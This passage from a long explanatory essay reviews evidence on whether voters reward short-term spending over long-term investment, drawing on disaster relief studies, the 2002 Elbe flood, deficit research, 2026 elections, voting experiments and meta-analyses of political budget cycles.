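| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $0.03 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $0.05 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $0.01 |

The amounts cover the three fiscal years before each election, in 2008 dollars, and leave out firefighting grants, most of which Congress introduced in response to terrorism. Officials at the federal emergency agency told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly because, after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, critics complained about how the government had treated victims, while few asked why it hadn't prepared better.

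### Why preparedness wins no votes

Healy and Malhotra's data do not support the idea that voters give more weight to the end of a term. Disaster relief in the last year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the last three years. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in a different sense, because voters do not reward spending to prevent disasters that have not happened yet.

Another possibility is that voters can't tell which president deserves credit for a project that takes a decade. About 45 per cent of preparedness spending went to projects that started and finished within a single presidential term, where that problem should be smaller, but voters didn't reward those either. They also didn't respond to the largest projects, which should be the easiest to notice, although Healy and Malhotra had no measure of press coverage.

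The form of the spending mattered more. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but not when it went to whole communities, for example to clear a town's debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending goes to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward a government that paid them to strengthen their roofs.

These results fit the multitask argument better than they fit Nordhaus's model, because voters can see a cheque but not a flood that was prevented. If visibility is the reason, longer terms or better-timed elections would do little for preparedness, since voters ignored even projects finished before they voted.

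The size of relief spending's effect on votes is somewhat uncertain because relief is not distributed at random. Counties where the president's party had won a one-point higher share of the vote at the previous election received 1.8 per cent more relief. Healy and Malhotra control for that earlier vote, but an administration might also favour places where its support is already rising. The estimated effect of relief would then include votes the party was going to win anyway. The result for preparedness spending is less vulnerable to this problem, because that spending was not related to past votes.

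Voters can learn to value prevention, at least for a while. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of Californians who voted on the question approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, although most of the work would do nothing for the county. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't account for all of it.

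A federal programme called Project Impact may have kept voters aware of disaster prevention. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats' vote held up 1.9 points better in the counties of those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme had helped to limit the damage.

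### How long gratitude lasts

Disaster relief wins votes at the next election, but a government that invests for the long term needs voters to remember for longer. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) tracks how one relief effort affected votes across three German elections.

In August 2002 the river Elbe rose to the highest level recorded in Dresden. Germany was to vote on 22 September, and most observers expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat, to lose. He had promised to bring unemployment below 3.5 million, but it stood at 4.3 million. Schröder sent about 45,000 soldiers to the flooded regions and announced emergency payments, the first of which went out two days later. People received €500 each, up to €2,000 per household, with more for damaged homes and businesses. A relief fund of €7.1 billion followed. It covered 78 per cent of the direct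 damage, compared with an average of about 45 per cent for major floods and earthquakes around the world in the 1990s.

Bechtel and Hainmueller compared the change in the Social Democrats' vote since 1998 in flooded districts with the change in districts that stayed dry. They estimated that the flood response raised the party's vote share in flooded districts by seven percentage points. The government kept its majority with 306 seats, four more than it needed.

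About a quarter of the gain, roughly two points, remained at the 2005 election, and none was left by 2009. Each extra vote in 2002 had cost about €63,000. Including the extra votes from 2005 lowers the cost to about €48,600 per vote.

These results give a rough check on the forgetting rates in Nordhaus's model. If gratitude fades at a constant rate and a quarter remains after three years, voters keep about 63 per cent of it each year. That corresponds to a forgetting rate of about 46 per cent, close to the low estimate of 50 per cent that Findley reports. At the same rate, only about 0.3 points would have remained by 2009, too little to detect. One flood is not enough to establish the rate, and the flooded districts lay along a single river, so anything else that won over voters in that part of Germany would distort the result.

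Bechtel and Hainmueller reasonably regard their estimate as an upper limit. The aid was enormous, it arrived a month before the vote, and everyone knew who had sent it. Few policies have those advantages. A reform of vocational training that raises wages eight years later will earn much less gratitude per euro, and perhaps none for the party that passed it. Still, voters remembered the aid to some extent after three years, so they are less forgetful than is commonly assumed. A government that does something large and visible in its first year can expect some of the credit to last until the election.

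### Deficits and spending

Brender and Drazen (2008), in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, studied 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003. They sorted the countries by income, age of democracy and electoral system, and found no group in which deficits helped incumbents win re-election. In rich countries and old democracies, a deficit made defeat more likely, whether the government ran it in the election year or earlier in the term.

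The American evidence is similar. In *Voters as Fiscal Conservatives* (1992), the economist Sam Peltzman examined elections for president, senator and governor from 1950 to 1988. He concluded that voters punish growth in federal and state spending, whatever the money is spent on.

There is also little evidence that voters punish governments for cutting deficits. *Economic determinants* cites a study of 19 rich countries from 1975 to 2008 by Alesina, Carloni and Lecce, who found no evidence that voters systematically remove governments that reduce deficits quickly. Popular governments may be more willing to make cuts, which weakens this evidence, but it still counts against the idea that voters always punish deficit cuts.

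Brender and Drazen's results on growth fit poorly with the American research. Faster growth raised the chance of re-election only in developing countries and new democracies. In the working-paper version, voters there responded to growth over the leader's whole term rather than in the election year. Voters in rich countries rewarded low inflation, not growth.

The studies may conflict partly because they measure different outcomes. Fair and Bartels explain a party's share of the vote, while Brender and Drazen explain whether the leader wins re-election. A two-point change in vote share can matter a great deal to a party without changing who holds office. Even so, Brender and Drazen's finding is a serious objection to any claim that voters everywhere judge governments on the last year before an election. The case that voters give more weight to growth late in a term relies heavily on evidence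 from the United States.

### Rewarding growth and punishing deficits

Voters can reward growth and still punish deficits because a deficit adds little growth for its size. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra deficit worth 1 per cent of national output adds 0.3 points to growth in the election year. Each point of growth wins the incumbent one point of the vote, but voters who dislike the borrowing take away half a point. The government gains 0.3 points of the vote and loses 0.5, a net loss of 0.2. A researcher who examined growth separately would still correctly find that voters reward it.

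Golden and Poterba estimated how much borrowing it takes to raise a president's approval. Their estimate suggests that borrowing raises approval only slightly, so a little disapproval of the borrowing would cancel the gain.

The results on disaster relief are also consistent with these findings. Healy and Malhotra tested whether counties that received more money voted differently from other counties in the same election. Their method removes anything that affected all counties that year, so it would miss a nationwide fall in the president's vote caused by taxpayers who resented the total cost. Relief could therefore win votes in the counties that receive it while its total cost loses votes nationwide. Peltzman's study and Brender and Drazen's come closer to measuring the total effect.

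Before an election, a politician who understood this would move money towards what people notice and keep the overall budget respectable, like the mayor in Rogoff's model, rather than simply spend more. That is worse for long-term investment than a general spending spree, because a government can borrow to pay for a spree without cutting spending on sewers.

Deficits and defeat may also go together because governments that expect to lose have the most to gain from gambling on extra borrowing, and because recessions widen deficits and reduce support for the government. Some of the punishment that researchers find could therefore reflect desperation or bad luck. That would weaken the claim that voters punish borrowing, but it wouldn't show that deficits reliably win elections.

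### Three elections in 2026

Three elections in 2026 show how hard it is to tell from a single result what voters reward. Nobody knows how each would have gone without the giveaways, and voters in all three had many other concerns.

Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, in office since 2010, lost the election in April, although his government had offered giveaways worth 2.2 per cent of national output before the vote. *Orbanomics failure costs Hungary’s strongman his grip on power*, a hostile analysis of his record in the Irish Times, attributes his defeat to stagnant growth, corruption, failing public services and, above all, inflation. Prices had risen 57 per cent since 2020, about twice the increase in the European Union as a whole. Orbán had also increased spending before the election of April 2022, which he won.

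If inflation did defeat Orbán, Hungarians were judging more than the last year before the election. Annual inflation had peaked above 25 per cent earlier in the term, and they evidently remembered what things used to cost. The 2022 stimulus may even have added to the price rises that hurt him four years later. In Nordhaus's model, the incumbent escapes the inflation he causes because it arrives after the vote, but Orbán had to face the voters again.

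In the United States, President Donald Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans kept both chambers of Congress in November. Gioino (2026), in *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress*, reports that the payments would have cost about $1.22 trillion and required congressional approval. Democrats won both chambers, taking at least six Senate seats from the Republicans.

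This is weak evidence about visible spending, because no money arrived before the vote for retrospective voters to reward. Voters who looked ahead had reason to doubt that it would come, since Trump had earlier suggested a $5,000 dividend from government savings and $2,000 cheques from tariff revenue, and neither appeared. In one survey, 57 per cent of registered voters doubted that he would pay even if his party won. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the Iran war, the cost of living and, in some places, new data centres were also important issues in this campaign.

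Brazil's government did spend before the election, and it won. Late in the campaign, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva raised Bolsa Família, a cash benefit that reaches 20 million families, by 15 per cent and announced subsidies, fuel tax cuts and debt relief. MercoPress' *Lula wins Brazil’s presidency for a fourth time* (2026) cites a newspaper's estimate that these measures would cost almost 300 billion reais through 2027. Lula had trailed Senator Flávio Bolsonaro by 45.2 to 47.0 per cent in the first round on 4 October, but won the runoff three weeks later with 51.8 per cent. The final count was 64,256,232 votes to 59,826,041, according to Diário de Suzano's *TSE aprova contas da campanha eleitoral da chapa de Lula e Alckmin* (2026).

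Social spending may be only part of the reason Lula won a fourth term as Brazil's president. KJZZ's *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026) says that his emphasis on it prevailed, but his campaign also worked hard to reach people who had not voted in the first round. The runoff produced nearly 5 million more valid votes, which is more than his margin of victory. His opponent, Bolsonaro, had promised to pardon his father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, who is serving 27 years for plotting a coup. One Lula voter in Rio de Janeiro thought the first round had made people aware of the risk of a Bolsonaro government. American tariffs on Brazilian goods, which Lula blamed on the Bolsonaro family, were another issue. Officials also extended voting by two hours, and Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, as PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is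 declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reported.

Before Brazil's previous election, in 2022, Jair Bolsonaro pushed through a package worth 68 billion reais, but he narrowly lost to Lula. People can therefore cite Hungary in 2022 and Brazil in 2026 as evidence that giveaways work, or Brazil in 2022 and Hungary in 2026 as evidence that they don't.

The Brazilian case is more useful for showing what might be cut to pay for a campaign. Brazil's fiscal council estimated that the measures from the end of the campaign could cost an extra 40 billion reais in 2027, a narrower count than the newspaper's. Its director told the news site iG (2026) that ministers would have about 140 billion reais in discretionary spending that year, of which 100 billion keeps the government running. The other 40 billion or so is for public investment, such as roads and other infrastructure.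 Unless Lula's government borrows the money or raises taxes, the measures would use up almost all of that investment budget.

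## Experiments on how voters judge a record

Suppose a government raises taxes to build a flood wall and then loses the election. Voters may have cared more about this year's income than about floods in twenty years. They may have forgotten the last flood, or never learned how much damage the wall would prevent. Or they may have wanted the wall but doubted that the government would finish it. The election result looks the same in every case, so researchers use experiments to tell these explanations apart.

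### Keeping or replacing an allocator

Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, modelled an election as a game played for money. Participants received payments from an "allocator" over a series of rounds, then chose whether to keep that allocator or take a new one. Some allocators were more generous than others, so it made sense to judge an allocator by the average of all its payments.

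Suppose a new allocator pays 10 a round on average. One incumbent has paid 14, 14, 8 and 8, an average of 11, and another has paid 6, 6, 12 and 12, an average of 9. A participant who weighs all the rounds equally keeps the first incumbent and replaces the second. A participant who looks only at the last two rounds does the opposite and earns less on average in both cases.

Huber and colleagues told participants to weigh all the payments equally and gave them a financial reason to do so. Participants who learned of the vote only shortly beforehand still gave recent payments too much weight, compared with those who had known about it for longer.

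Impatience cannot explain why participants gave more weight to recent payments, because all the payments had already arrived. Participants also had no reason to think that recent rounds were a better guide to the future. The most likely explanation is that people who don't expect to have to judge don't keep count, so they remember the latest payments when they have to choose. A voter who starts to follow politics two months before an election is in a similar position.

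In another of the experiments, rhetoric led participants to give recent payments more weight. An incumbent with a good final year can therefore gain by talking about it, although in a real campaign the opposition would talk about the other three years. An unrelated lottery also influenced whether participants kept the allocator, so removing the bias towards recent results would not by itself make people accurate judges of an incumbent.

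The stakes in the game were far smaller than in an election, and people might take more care when their livelihoods are involved. But the game was much easier than voting because it had a single measure of performance and a clear rule for using it. There is little reason to expect the same people to weigh a president's record more evenly.

### What happens when voters see the total

Participants in the allocator game had to remember payments as they arrived, but Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found a similar bias in people who did not have to rely on memory.

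These experiments were meant to explain why votes for president follow the election-year economy so closely. In an article for YouGov, Lenz narrowed the period that matters to the last six months before the election. Voters' focus on this period could have large consequences, since the timing of booms and recessions is mostly chance. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz 2014) suggests that if the financial crisis had hit in 2009 instead of 2008, Americans might well have elected John McCain rather than Barack Obama.

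Voters don't seem to know that they judge presidents this way. People told Healy and Lenz that they gave all four years of a term roughly equal weight when assessing a president's economic performance, with a little more for the recent ones. The researchers then showed participants graphs of the economy in each year of a term without naming the president. Healy and Lenz report that participants consistently rated the economy of Bill Clinton's first term much more highly than that of Jimmy Carter's term, although Carter's had higher total growth and higher income throughout.

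The table shows how that can happen, using made-up figures for a household that starts with an income of $50,000 a year.

| Year of term | Early boom: growth | Early boom: income | Late boom: growth | Late boom: income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | $52,000 | 1% | $50,500 |
| 2 | 4% | $54,080 | 1% | $51,005 |
| 3 | 3% | $55,702 | 2% | $52,025 |
| 4 | 0% | $55,702 | 4% | $54,106 |

The household earns more in every year with the early boom, and almost $10,000 more over the term. But someone who judges by growth in the last year prefers the late boom.

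Even equal weights are too generous to the late boom. A rise in the first year adds to income in all four years, while the same rise in the fourth year adds to income in only one. A voter who cared about the money earned during the term would therefore give the first year about four times the weight of the last. (There is a case for giving it less than that, because some of the growth in the first year is the previous government's doing.)

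Healy and Lenz ran more than two dozen studies of this kind, and participants kept judging the record by the final year of the term. But when participants were also given the total growth over the term, they stopped emphasizing the final year.

Their explanation is that voters want to know total growth but rarely see it, because the news media and the government mostly report the latest figures. Voters then use growth in the final year instead, without noticing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this attribute substitution. Similarly, colonoscopy patients can remember the whole procedure as less painful when doctors add a period of mild pain at the end.

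So forgetting cannot be the only cause of the bias. Nordhaus modelled the bias as fading memory, but people looking at a graph can see all four years. Participants also don't seem to have thought the last year was the best guide to the next term, because the total would then have given them little reason to change their judgement.

The way the figures are expressed also affects how people judge a record. Healy and Lenz found that the bias towards the end of the term returned when they gave people growth rates instead of incomes. In an example from Slashdot's *How Voter Shortsightedness Skews Elections*, average income goes from $32,400 to $33,100 and then to $33,800. Income rises by a steady $700 a year, but the growth rate slows from 2.2 to 2.1 per cent.

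A less flattering interpretation of these results is that people may rely on whichever figure is easiest to use, whether that is the latest growth rate or the total, and may say they weigh all four years equally because it sounds fair. Publishing the total should help under either interpretation, but only if voters give it as much attention during a campaign as participants did in the experiment. That seems doubtful, because journalists report what has changed since last month and an incumbent with a strong final year has no reason to mention a weak total.

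The bias might also have a selection effect, changing which politicians hold office. A Berkeley press release on the research, *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns* (2014), warned that poorly informed voters are more likely to elect the best economic manipulators than the best leaders. However, if booms are timed mostly by chance, voters who judge by the final year mostly reward luck, which helps a far-sighted mayor like Ada as often as a short-term one like Ben. Manipulators have an advantage only to the extent that they can time growth, and Golden and Poterba's estimates suggest that this would be expensive for presidents.

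### Do the results carry over to elections?

Hart and Matthews object that earlier experiments often gave participants a finished record and asked for a verdict, whereas voters take in news over several years and form opinions along the way. Hart and Matthews ran eleven experiments that let people take in information and judge it more freely, and still found a clear bias towards recent performance. But participants formed judgements quickly and made reasonable use of what they knew. The experiments gave little support to theories of "blind retrospection", in which voters reward and punish incumbents for events outside their control. This is hard to reconcile with the lottery result of Huber and colleagues, and the difference may come from how much the two designs let people work out for themselves.

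Some researchers doubt that the bias exists outside experiments. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance voters look across their entire record* summarises a study in which Americans were no more likely to rely on the past few months than on the president's whole record. The article cautioned Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign against counting on voters to have short memories. The study's title, *More Misinformed than Myopic*, suggests that voters instead get the record wrong.

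Swedish evidence helps explain the conflict. In survey experiments, Swedes show the same bias towards the final year as Americans. But when researchers compared people's votes in the 2010 election with their personal incomes over the previous four years, they found no such bias. Income changes counted most in the first year of the term, when the government introduced a large tax cut.

This result is what we would expect from Healy and Lenz's explanation, since people know their own pay without reading about it in a newspaper. Voters rely on the final year when they judge the national economy, because they lack a total for the whole term, and do better when they judge their own finances. But the result comes from only one election, and a large tax cut is easier to remember than most changes in income.

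The biggest omission from the experiments is political parties. An unlabelled graph does not show whether the president was a Democrat or a Republican, but most voters know which party they prefer before they look at any figures. A bias that greatly changes how participants rate an economy might therefore change few votes, though a few could be enough to decide a close election.

### Benefits that arrive in forty years

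In all these experiments, people judge something that has already happened. Supporting long-term investment is harder, because voters have to give something up now in return for a promise.

Citizens who doubt that a promised benefit will arrive can look impatient. Suppose that in every five-year period there is a 10 per cent chance that some government will divert the money for the benefit to another purpose. A benefit due in 5 years then has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, and one due in 40 years has a 43 per cent chance. Even a perfectly patient citizen would value the later benefit less than half as much as the earlier one.

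In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tried to separate the two explanations. In 2008 they gave a sample of Americans a policy brief about Social Security's finances. It described a reform that would impose costs immediately to prevent a later crisis, much like the reforms of 1977 and 1983. Some participants read that the crisis would come in 5 years if nobody acted, and others read that it would come in 40. These dates roughly matched what conservatives and liberals were claiming at the time. Participants then said whether they supported the plan, whether they would be willing to pay for it, and whether the government should adopt it.

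In their summary for Good Authority, a political science website, Jacobs and Matthews report that support was nearly 20 per cent higher when the benefits were 5 years away than when they were 40.

Some of that difference is reasonable, because the slow reform was a much worse deal. People would have to pay for 35 more years before they saw any benefit. Jacobs and Matthews calculated that, at an interest rate of 2.9 per cent, the benefit would have to be roughly 17 times larger in the 40-year version to compensate. Raising it that much would also have spoiled the comparison, because people would have reacted to the size of the figure. But an investor would have seen a much bigger difference between the two reforms than the participants did, so by that standard the participants were surprisingly tolerant of delay.

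Jacobs and Matthews then investigated why support fell. They checked whether delay mattered more to people with traits that other research had linked to impatience, and they sorted the considerations participants mentioned. They found little evidence that impatience was important. Opposition to the slow reform also did not seem to come from people expecting to be richer later and preferring to pay then.

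Trust mattered much more. In *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), Jacobs and Matthews reported that people who trusted the government to use resources wisely showed no detectable preference for the faster reform, while people with little trust were highly sensitive to the delay. Both effects were strongest when the brief encouraged participants to think about what the reform would cost them personally.

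Jacobs and Matthews attribute the bias towards the present "in large part" to uncertainty, and their data don't support a more exact claim. They assigned the delay at random but could not do the same with trust, so trusting people may have differed from the others in some other way that affected their answers. Jacobs and Matthews checked whether trusting people had skimmed the brief and missed the dates. With suitable controls, trust made no significant difference to how long people spent reading or to when they thought the benefits would arrive. The sample also had few very trusting people. Only 25 participants gave the most trusting answer to a question about government waste, and the researchers had to combine them with the next most trusting group.

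Jacobs and Matthews later varied the institutions instead, which they could assign at random. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017) reports three survey experiments with representative American samples, which varied the rules for a public investment and who had authority over it. Support depended on whether the arrangements made the promised benefits credible. Citizens know that officials may want to break the promise after the money has come in, a problem similar to the one Alesina's unions face when a government promises low inflation.

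Jacobs and Matthews conclude that much anti-tax feeling in the United States comes from mistrust of particular institutions, and that taxpayers want "ironclad assurances" about how officials will use their money. This is encouraging for supporters of long-term investment, because institutions are easier to change than people's patience. But survey participants only have to accept the description of a reliable institution. Creating one is harder, because voters have to believe that the next government will not repeal its rules.

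### Impatience, information and trust

Other experiments also suggest that impatience is modest, but they cast doubt on the importance of trust. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policies that differ in several ways at once, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. When researchers offered policies whose rewards would arrive only after several elections, people only slightly preferred those with faster rewards. Political trust did not affect how people responded to the delay.

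The difference in design may explain the disagreement. Jacobs and Matthews' participants considered one reform with a clear cost and a date. People in a conjoint experiment have many features to compare, so they may think less about the delay and never ask whether the reward will arrive. That would fit Jacobs and Matthews' finding that trust matters most when people are thinking about the cost. Real campaigns could resemble either experiment, depending on whether the opposition draws attention to the cost.

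Impatience is also hard to measure. Someone who prefers $100 today to $120 next year may be impatient, or may just want to avoid risk. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* that standard measures mix these motives together. They adapted a laboratory method called convex time budgets for large surveys. Participants divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later date, and the money they leave for later grows by an amount that varies from one choice to the next. Researchers can better separate patience from attitudes to risk by seeing how the split changes with the terms. Jacobs and Matthews relied on rougher indicators, so their failure to find much impatience is less conclusive.

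Even so, impatience is probably the smallest cause of voters' focus on the short term. The bias towards the last year of a term disappeared when people saw the total for the whole term, which would not have happened if they had cared less about the earlier years. For promised benefits, the evidence for distrust is stronger than the evidence for impatience, though the conjoint results leave the size of distrust's effect uncertain.

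If governments and newspapers published total growth over a president's four-year term, voters could judge the whole record more fairly, and incumbents would have less reason to save good news for the end. This would not do much for long-term investment, because even a voter who weighed all four years perfectly would see almost no return from a water main whose benefits arrive over decades. Ada's pipes would appear in the town's accounts for the term mainly as a cost.

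To win votes for the pipes, Ada would have to persuade people that the benefits will arrive, and voters are sometimes right to doubt that. If later mayors are likely to spend the repair fund on something else, a patient and well-informed voter has good reason to oppose paying into it.

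## National budgets and economies around elections

Nordhaus's model predicts low unemployment before an election and high unemployment after it. In the early 1990s Alberto Alesina, Gerald Cohen and Nouriel Roubini looked for this pattern in 18 rich democracies and found very little sign of it in growth or unemployment. They did find some signs of looser budgets and looser monetary policy before elections, and inflation tended to jump afterwards.

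A small pre-election boom would be hard to detect because growth varies so much for other reasons. Suppose a pre-election budget adds 0.3 percentage points to growth, growth otherwise differs from its average by about 2 points in a typical year, and one year in four is an election year. A researcher would need about 240 elections for an even chance of finding a statistically significant effect, which would take more than 900 years in a country with four-year terms. Pooling many countries helps, but the result of Alesina and his colleagues is better evidence against large, regular booms than against small ones.

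Pulatov and Ahmad found an exception in post-communist Europe, where spending before elections did reduce unemployment, according to *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27* (Afonso, Alves and Leal, 2026).

Since then, most researchers have looked for cycles in budgets instead. *Political Budget Cycles* (Cazals and Mandon, 2016), a statistical review of this research, attributes the shift to the argument that elections affect policy tools more reliably than policy results.

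### How researchers isolate the effect of an election

Most cross-country studies use some version of the same regression. In the form used by de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023), in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, it is

$$f_{i,t} = \beta_0 f_{i,t-1} + \beta_1 E_{i,t} + \beta_2 X_{i,t} + \mu_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $f_{i,t}$ is a budget figure for country $i$ in year $t$, such as the deficit as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), and $E_{i,t}$ marks elections. The researcher wants to estimate $\beta_1$, the change in the budget figure around an election. $X_{i,t}$ is a set of controls such as growth, inflation and debt, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the unexplained remainder.

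The country effect $\mu_i$ removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect $\tau_t$ removes changes that affect all of them in the same year, much as Healy and Malhotra did for American counties. Suppose that Northland normally runs a deficit of 1 per cent of GDP and Southland one of 4 per cent. In a recession year, Northland holds an election and its deficit reaches 3.5 per cent, while Southland holds none and its deficit reaches 6 per cent. Northland is 2.5 points above its usual level and Southland 2 points above, so the regression would estimate that the election increased the deficit by half a point. Comparing the two deficits directly would instead suggest that elections reduce deficits.

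The equation includes last year's budget figure because budgets change slowly. It controls for growth because spending rises as a share of GDP in a recession even if the government spends nothing extra.

Researchers also have to decide which year counts as the election year. If a country votes in January, nearly all the spending meant to influence the vote takes place in the previous calendar year. De Haan and colleagues therefore split each election between two years. An election in April counts as 4/12 in its own year and 8/12 in the year before.

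The regression estimates can still be biased if governments call elections when the budget already looks good. When de Haan and colleagues dropped elections held earlier or later than the rules prescribed, their sample shrank from 104 countries to 85, but the estimates for deficits and total spending hardly changed.

### Developing countries and new democracies

In Shi and Svensson's model, every incumbent overspends. They tested the model on data from 85 countries between 1975 and 1995 and found that deficits rose by almost 1 percentage point of GDP on average in election years, and by more in developing countries than in rich ones. In *Conditional Political Budget Cycles*, an earlier version of their paper, they traced the rise in deficits to both higher spending and lower revenue.

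Brender and Drazen offered a different explanation in *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies* (2005). They argued that the cycle researchers find in larger groups of countries comes from the new democracies among them, where voters have little experience of elections. Other national characteristics could therefore seem to matter when they do not. Suppose that an election adds 1 per cent of GDP to the deficit in a new democracy and nothing elsewhere. If new democracies hold 60 per cent of the elections in poor countries and 10 per cent of those in rich ones, a researcher who sorts countries by income will find a cycle of 0.6 per cent of GDP in the poor group and 0.1 per cent in the rich one, even though income has no effect on it.

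Cazals and Mandon's review supports Brender and Drazen. Among the studies it covered, those of established democracies reported much smaller cycles than those of young ones, while a country's income made no detectable difference.

The evidence from de Haan and colleagues, which covers 104 emerging and developing economies from 1993 to 2022, fits less well. In the table, primary spending and the primary deficit both exclude interest on debt.

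| Budget item | Average, per cent of GDP | Change around elections, points of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary deficit | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Primary spending | 23 | +0.5 |
| Government wages | 6.1 | +0.1 |
| Indirect taxes | 11 | −0.3 |

A typical election doubled the average primary deficit. De Haan and colleagues found no difference in this effect between a new democracy's first four elections and its later ones, or between democracies and other regimes, which held about two-fifths of the elections in the sample.

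Brender and Drazen argued that a budget cycle makes sense only where the incumbent might lose. Autocrats may have other motives, since a huge victory can discourage rivals and show support for the regime. The comparison between regimes is also imprecise and could miss a small but real difference. Still, if rulers who cannot lose also spend more before elections, fear of defeat can't fully explain the cycle.

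Governments in these countries mostly reversed the rise in spending within a year after an election, and about half of the reversal came from cuts to public investment. Wages had risen significantly before the vote, but investment had not. This is some of the most direct cross-country evidence that elections reduce spending on long-term projects. Ebeke and Ölçer had earlier found that governments in low-income countries also cut investment, but not day-to-day spending, two years after elections.

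De Haan and colleagues found no significant fall in the deficit during the year after the vote, and concluded that deficits ratchet up from one election to the next, which can only be partly true. A country that held seven elections over the period and added 0.6 points each time, without reversing any of it, would finish with a primary deficit more than 4 points larger than at the start. The primary deficit averaged only 0.6 per cent of GDP over the whole period, so government action or other changes must later have reversed much of the increase.

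### Publication bias and the size of the cycle

Any one study can find a cycle by chance. Publication bias makes this worse, because researchers and journals report studies that find an effect more often than studies that find none. A meta-analysis, which treats the results of earlier studies as data, can test for this bias and try to correct it.

Studies measure budgets and elections in different ways, so a meta-analyst has to put their results on a common scale. The usual one here is the partial correlation,

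$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + df}}$$

where $t$ is a study's estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its likely error) and $df$ is roughly the number of observations. By convention, results are statistically significant when $t$ reaches about 2. That corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.10 in a study with 400 observations and 0.05 in one with 1,600. Researchers usually call anything below 0.10 small.

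*Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips, 2016) combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. The average partial correlation between elections and spending was about 0.05, so elections accounted for only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in spending that the other variables left unexplained. The correlation with revenue was similar in size but negative, and the correlation with the budget balance was about twice as large, at −0.11. Philips found publication bias, but the cycles remained statistically significant after he corrected for it.

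Cazals and Mandon's 2016 draft shows how such a correction works. They fitted

$$r_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 SE_i$$

where $SE_i$ is the standard error of result $i$. If researchers report everything they find, small and imprecise studies will scatter more widely than large ones, but around the same average, so $\beta_1$ will be zero. If they tend to report only significant results, the imprecise studies that survive will be those with large estimates, and $\beta_1$ will be positive. The constant $\beta_0$ then estimates what a perfectly precise study would find.

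Cazals and Mandon put $\beta_0$ between 0.021 and 0.033 and $\beta_1$ between 0.64 and 0.92. With round values of 0.03 and 0.8, a study with about 400 observations, which has a standard error of 0.05, would report a partial correlation of about 0.07 on average, and more than half of that would be bias. A study with 2,500 observations would report about 0.046.

Part of this pattern could arise without selective reporting. New democracies have short records, so studies of them tend to be imprecise. If their cycles really are larger, these imprecise studies will report larger effects. But Cazals and Mandon also found that the $t$ values in published and unpublished papers bunched around 2, about where a result becomes statistically significant, which is hard to explain without some selective reporting.

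In earlier drafts, Mandon and Cazals concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, but less than researchers claim. The published article, *Political Budget Cycles* (2019), instead reports "little, if any, systematic evidence" that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, and much clearer evidence that researchers report selectively.

| Review | Studies | Estimates | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
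| Cazals and Mandon, 2015 draft | 58 | over 1,700 | Real cycle, exaggerated by researchers |
| Cazals and Mandon, 2016 draft | 57 | 1,331 usable, of 1,726 | Small but real cycle, exaggerated by researchers |
| Philips, 2016 | 88 | 1,198 | Small cycle that survives correction |
| Mandon and Cazals, 2019 | 46 | 1,037 | Little systematic evidence of a cycle |

Part of the disagreement with Philips probably comes from what each review covers. Nearly half of Philips's estimates come from studies of a single country, and more than a third concern municipal or state elections. He found stronger spending cycles at those levels than in national government. Cazals and Mandon's draft used only regressions that covered national budgets in at least two countries. Averaged across all levels, governments could therefore have a small cycle even if national governments had almost none.

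Other differences between the two reviews matter less. Cazals and Mandon included unpublished papers, which Philips left out, but they found in their draft that those papers did not report noticeably smaller cycles. Both reviews also corrected for publication bias with the same family of methods.

The size of the effect matters more. At 0.02 or 0.03, the corrected average is so close to zero that choices about which studies to include and how to weight them can decide whether it looks real. Between the 2016 draft and the published article, the number of usable estimates fell by about a fifth and the conclusion changed from a small cycle to hardly any. De Haan and colleagues later summarised both published reviews as finding cycles that are statistically significant but economically small. That summary fits Philips and the drafts well, but Mandon and Cazals's 2019 conclusion was more sceptical.

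Philips and the 2016 draft agree that the evidence is strongest for deficits. This makes sense if governments use different tools. If half of them raise spending by 1 point of GDP before an election and the other half cut taxes by 1 point, spending rises and revenue falls by only half a point on average, but every government's deficit grows by a full point. A study looking for one tool that governments favour could then miss a cycle that is clear in the budget balance.

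### Spending in the European Union

Afonso and colleagues studied the 27 current members of the European Union from 2000 to 2024. With quarterly data, they could define the election period as the quarter of the vote and the three before it. They compared each quarter's budget with that of the same quarter a year earlier to keep seasonal spending from distorting the results.

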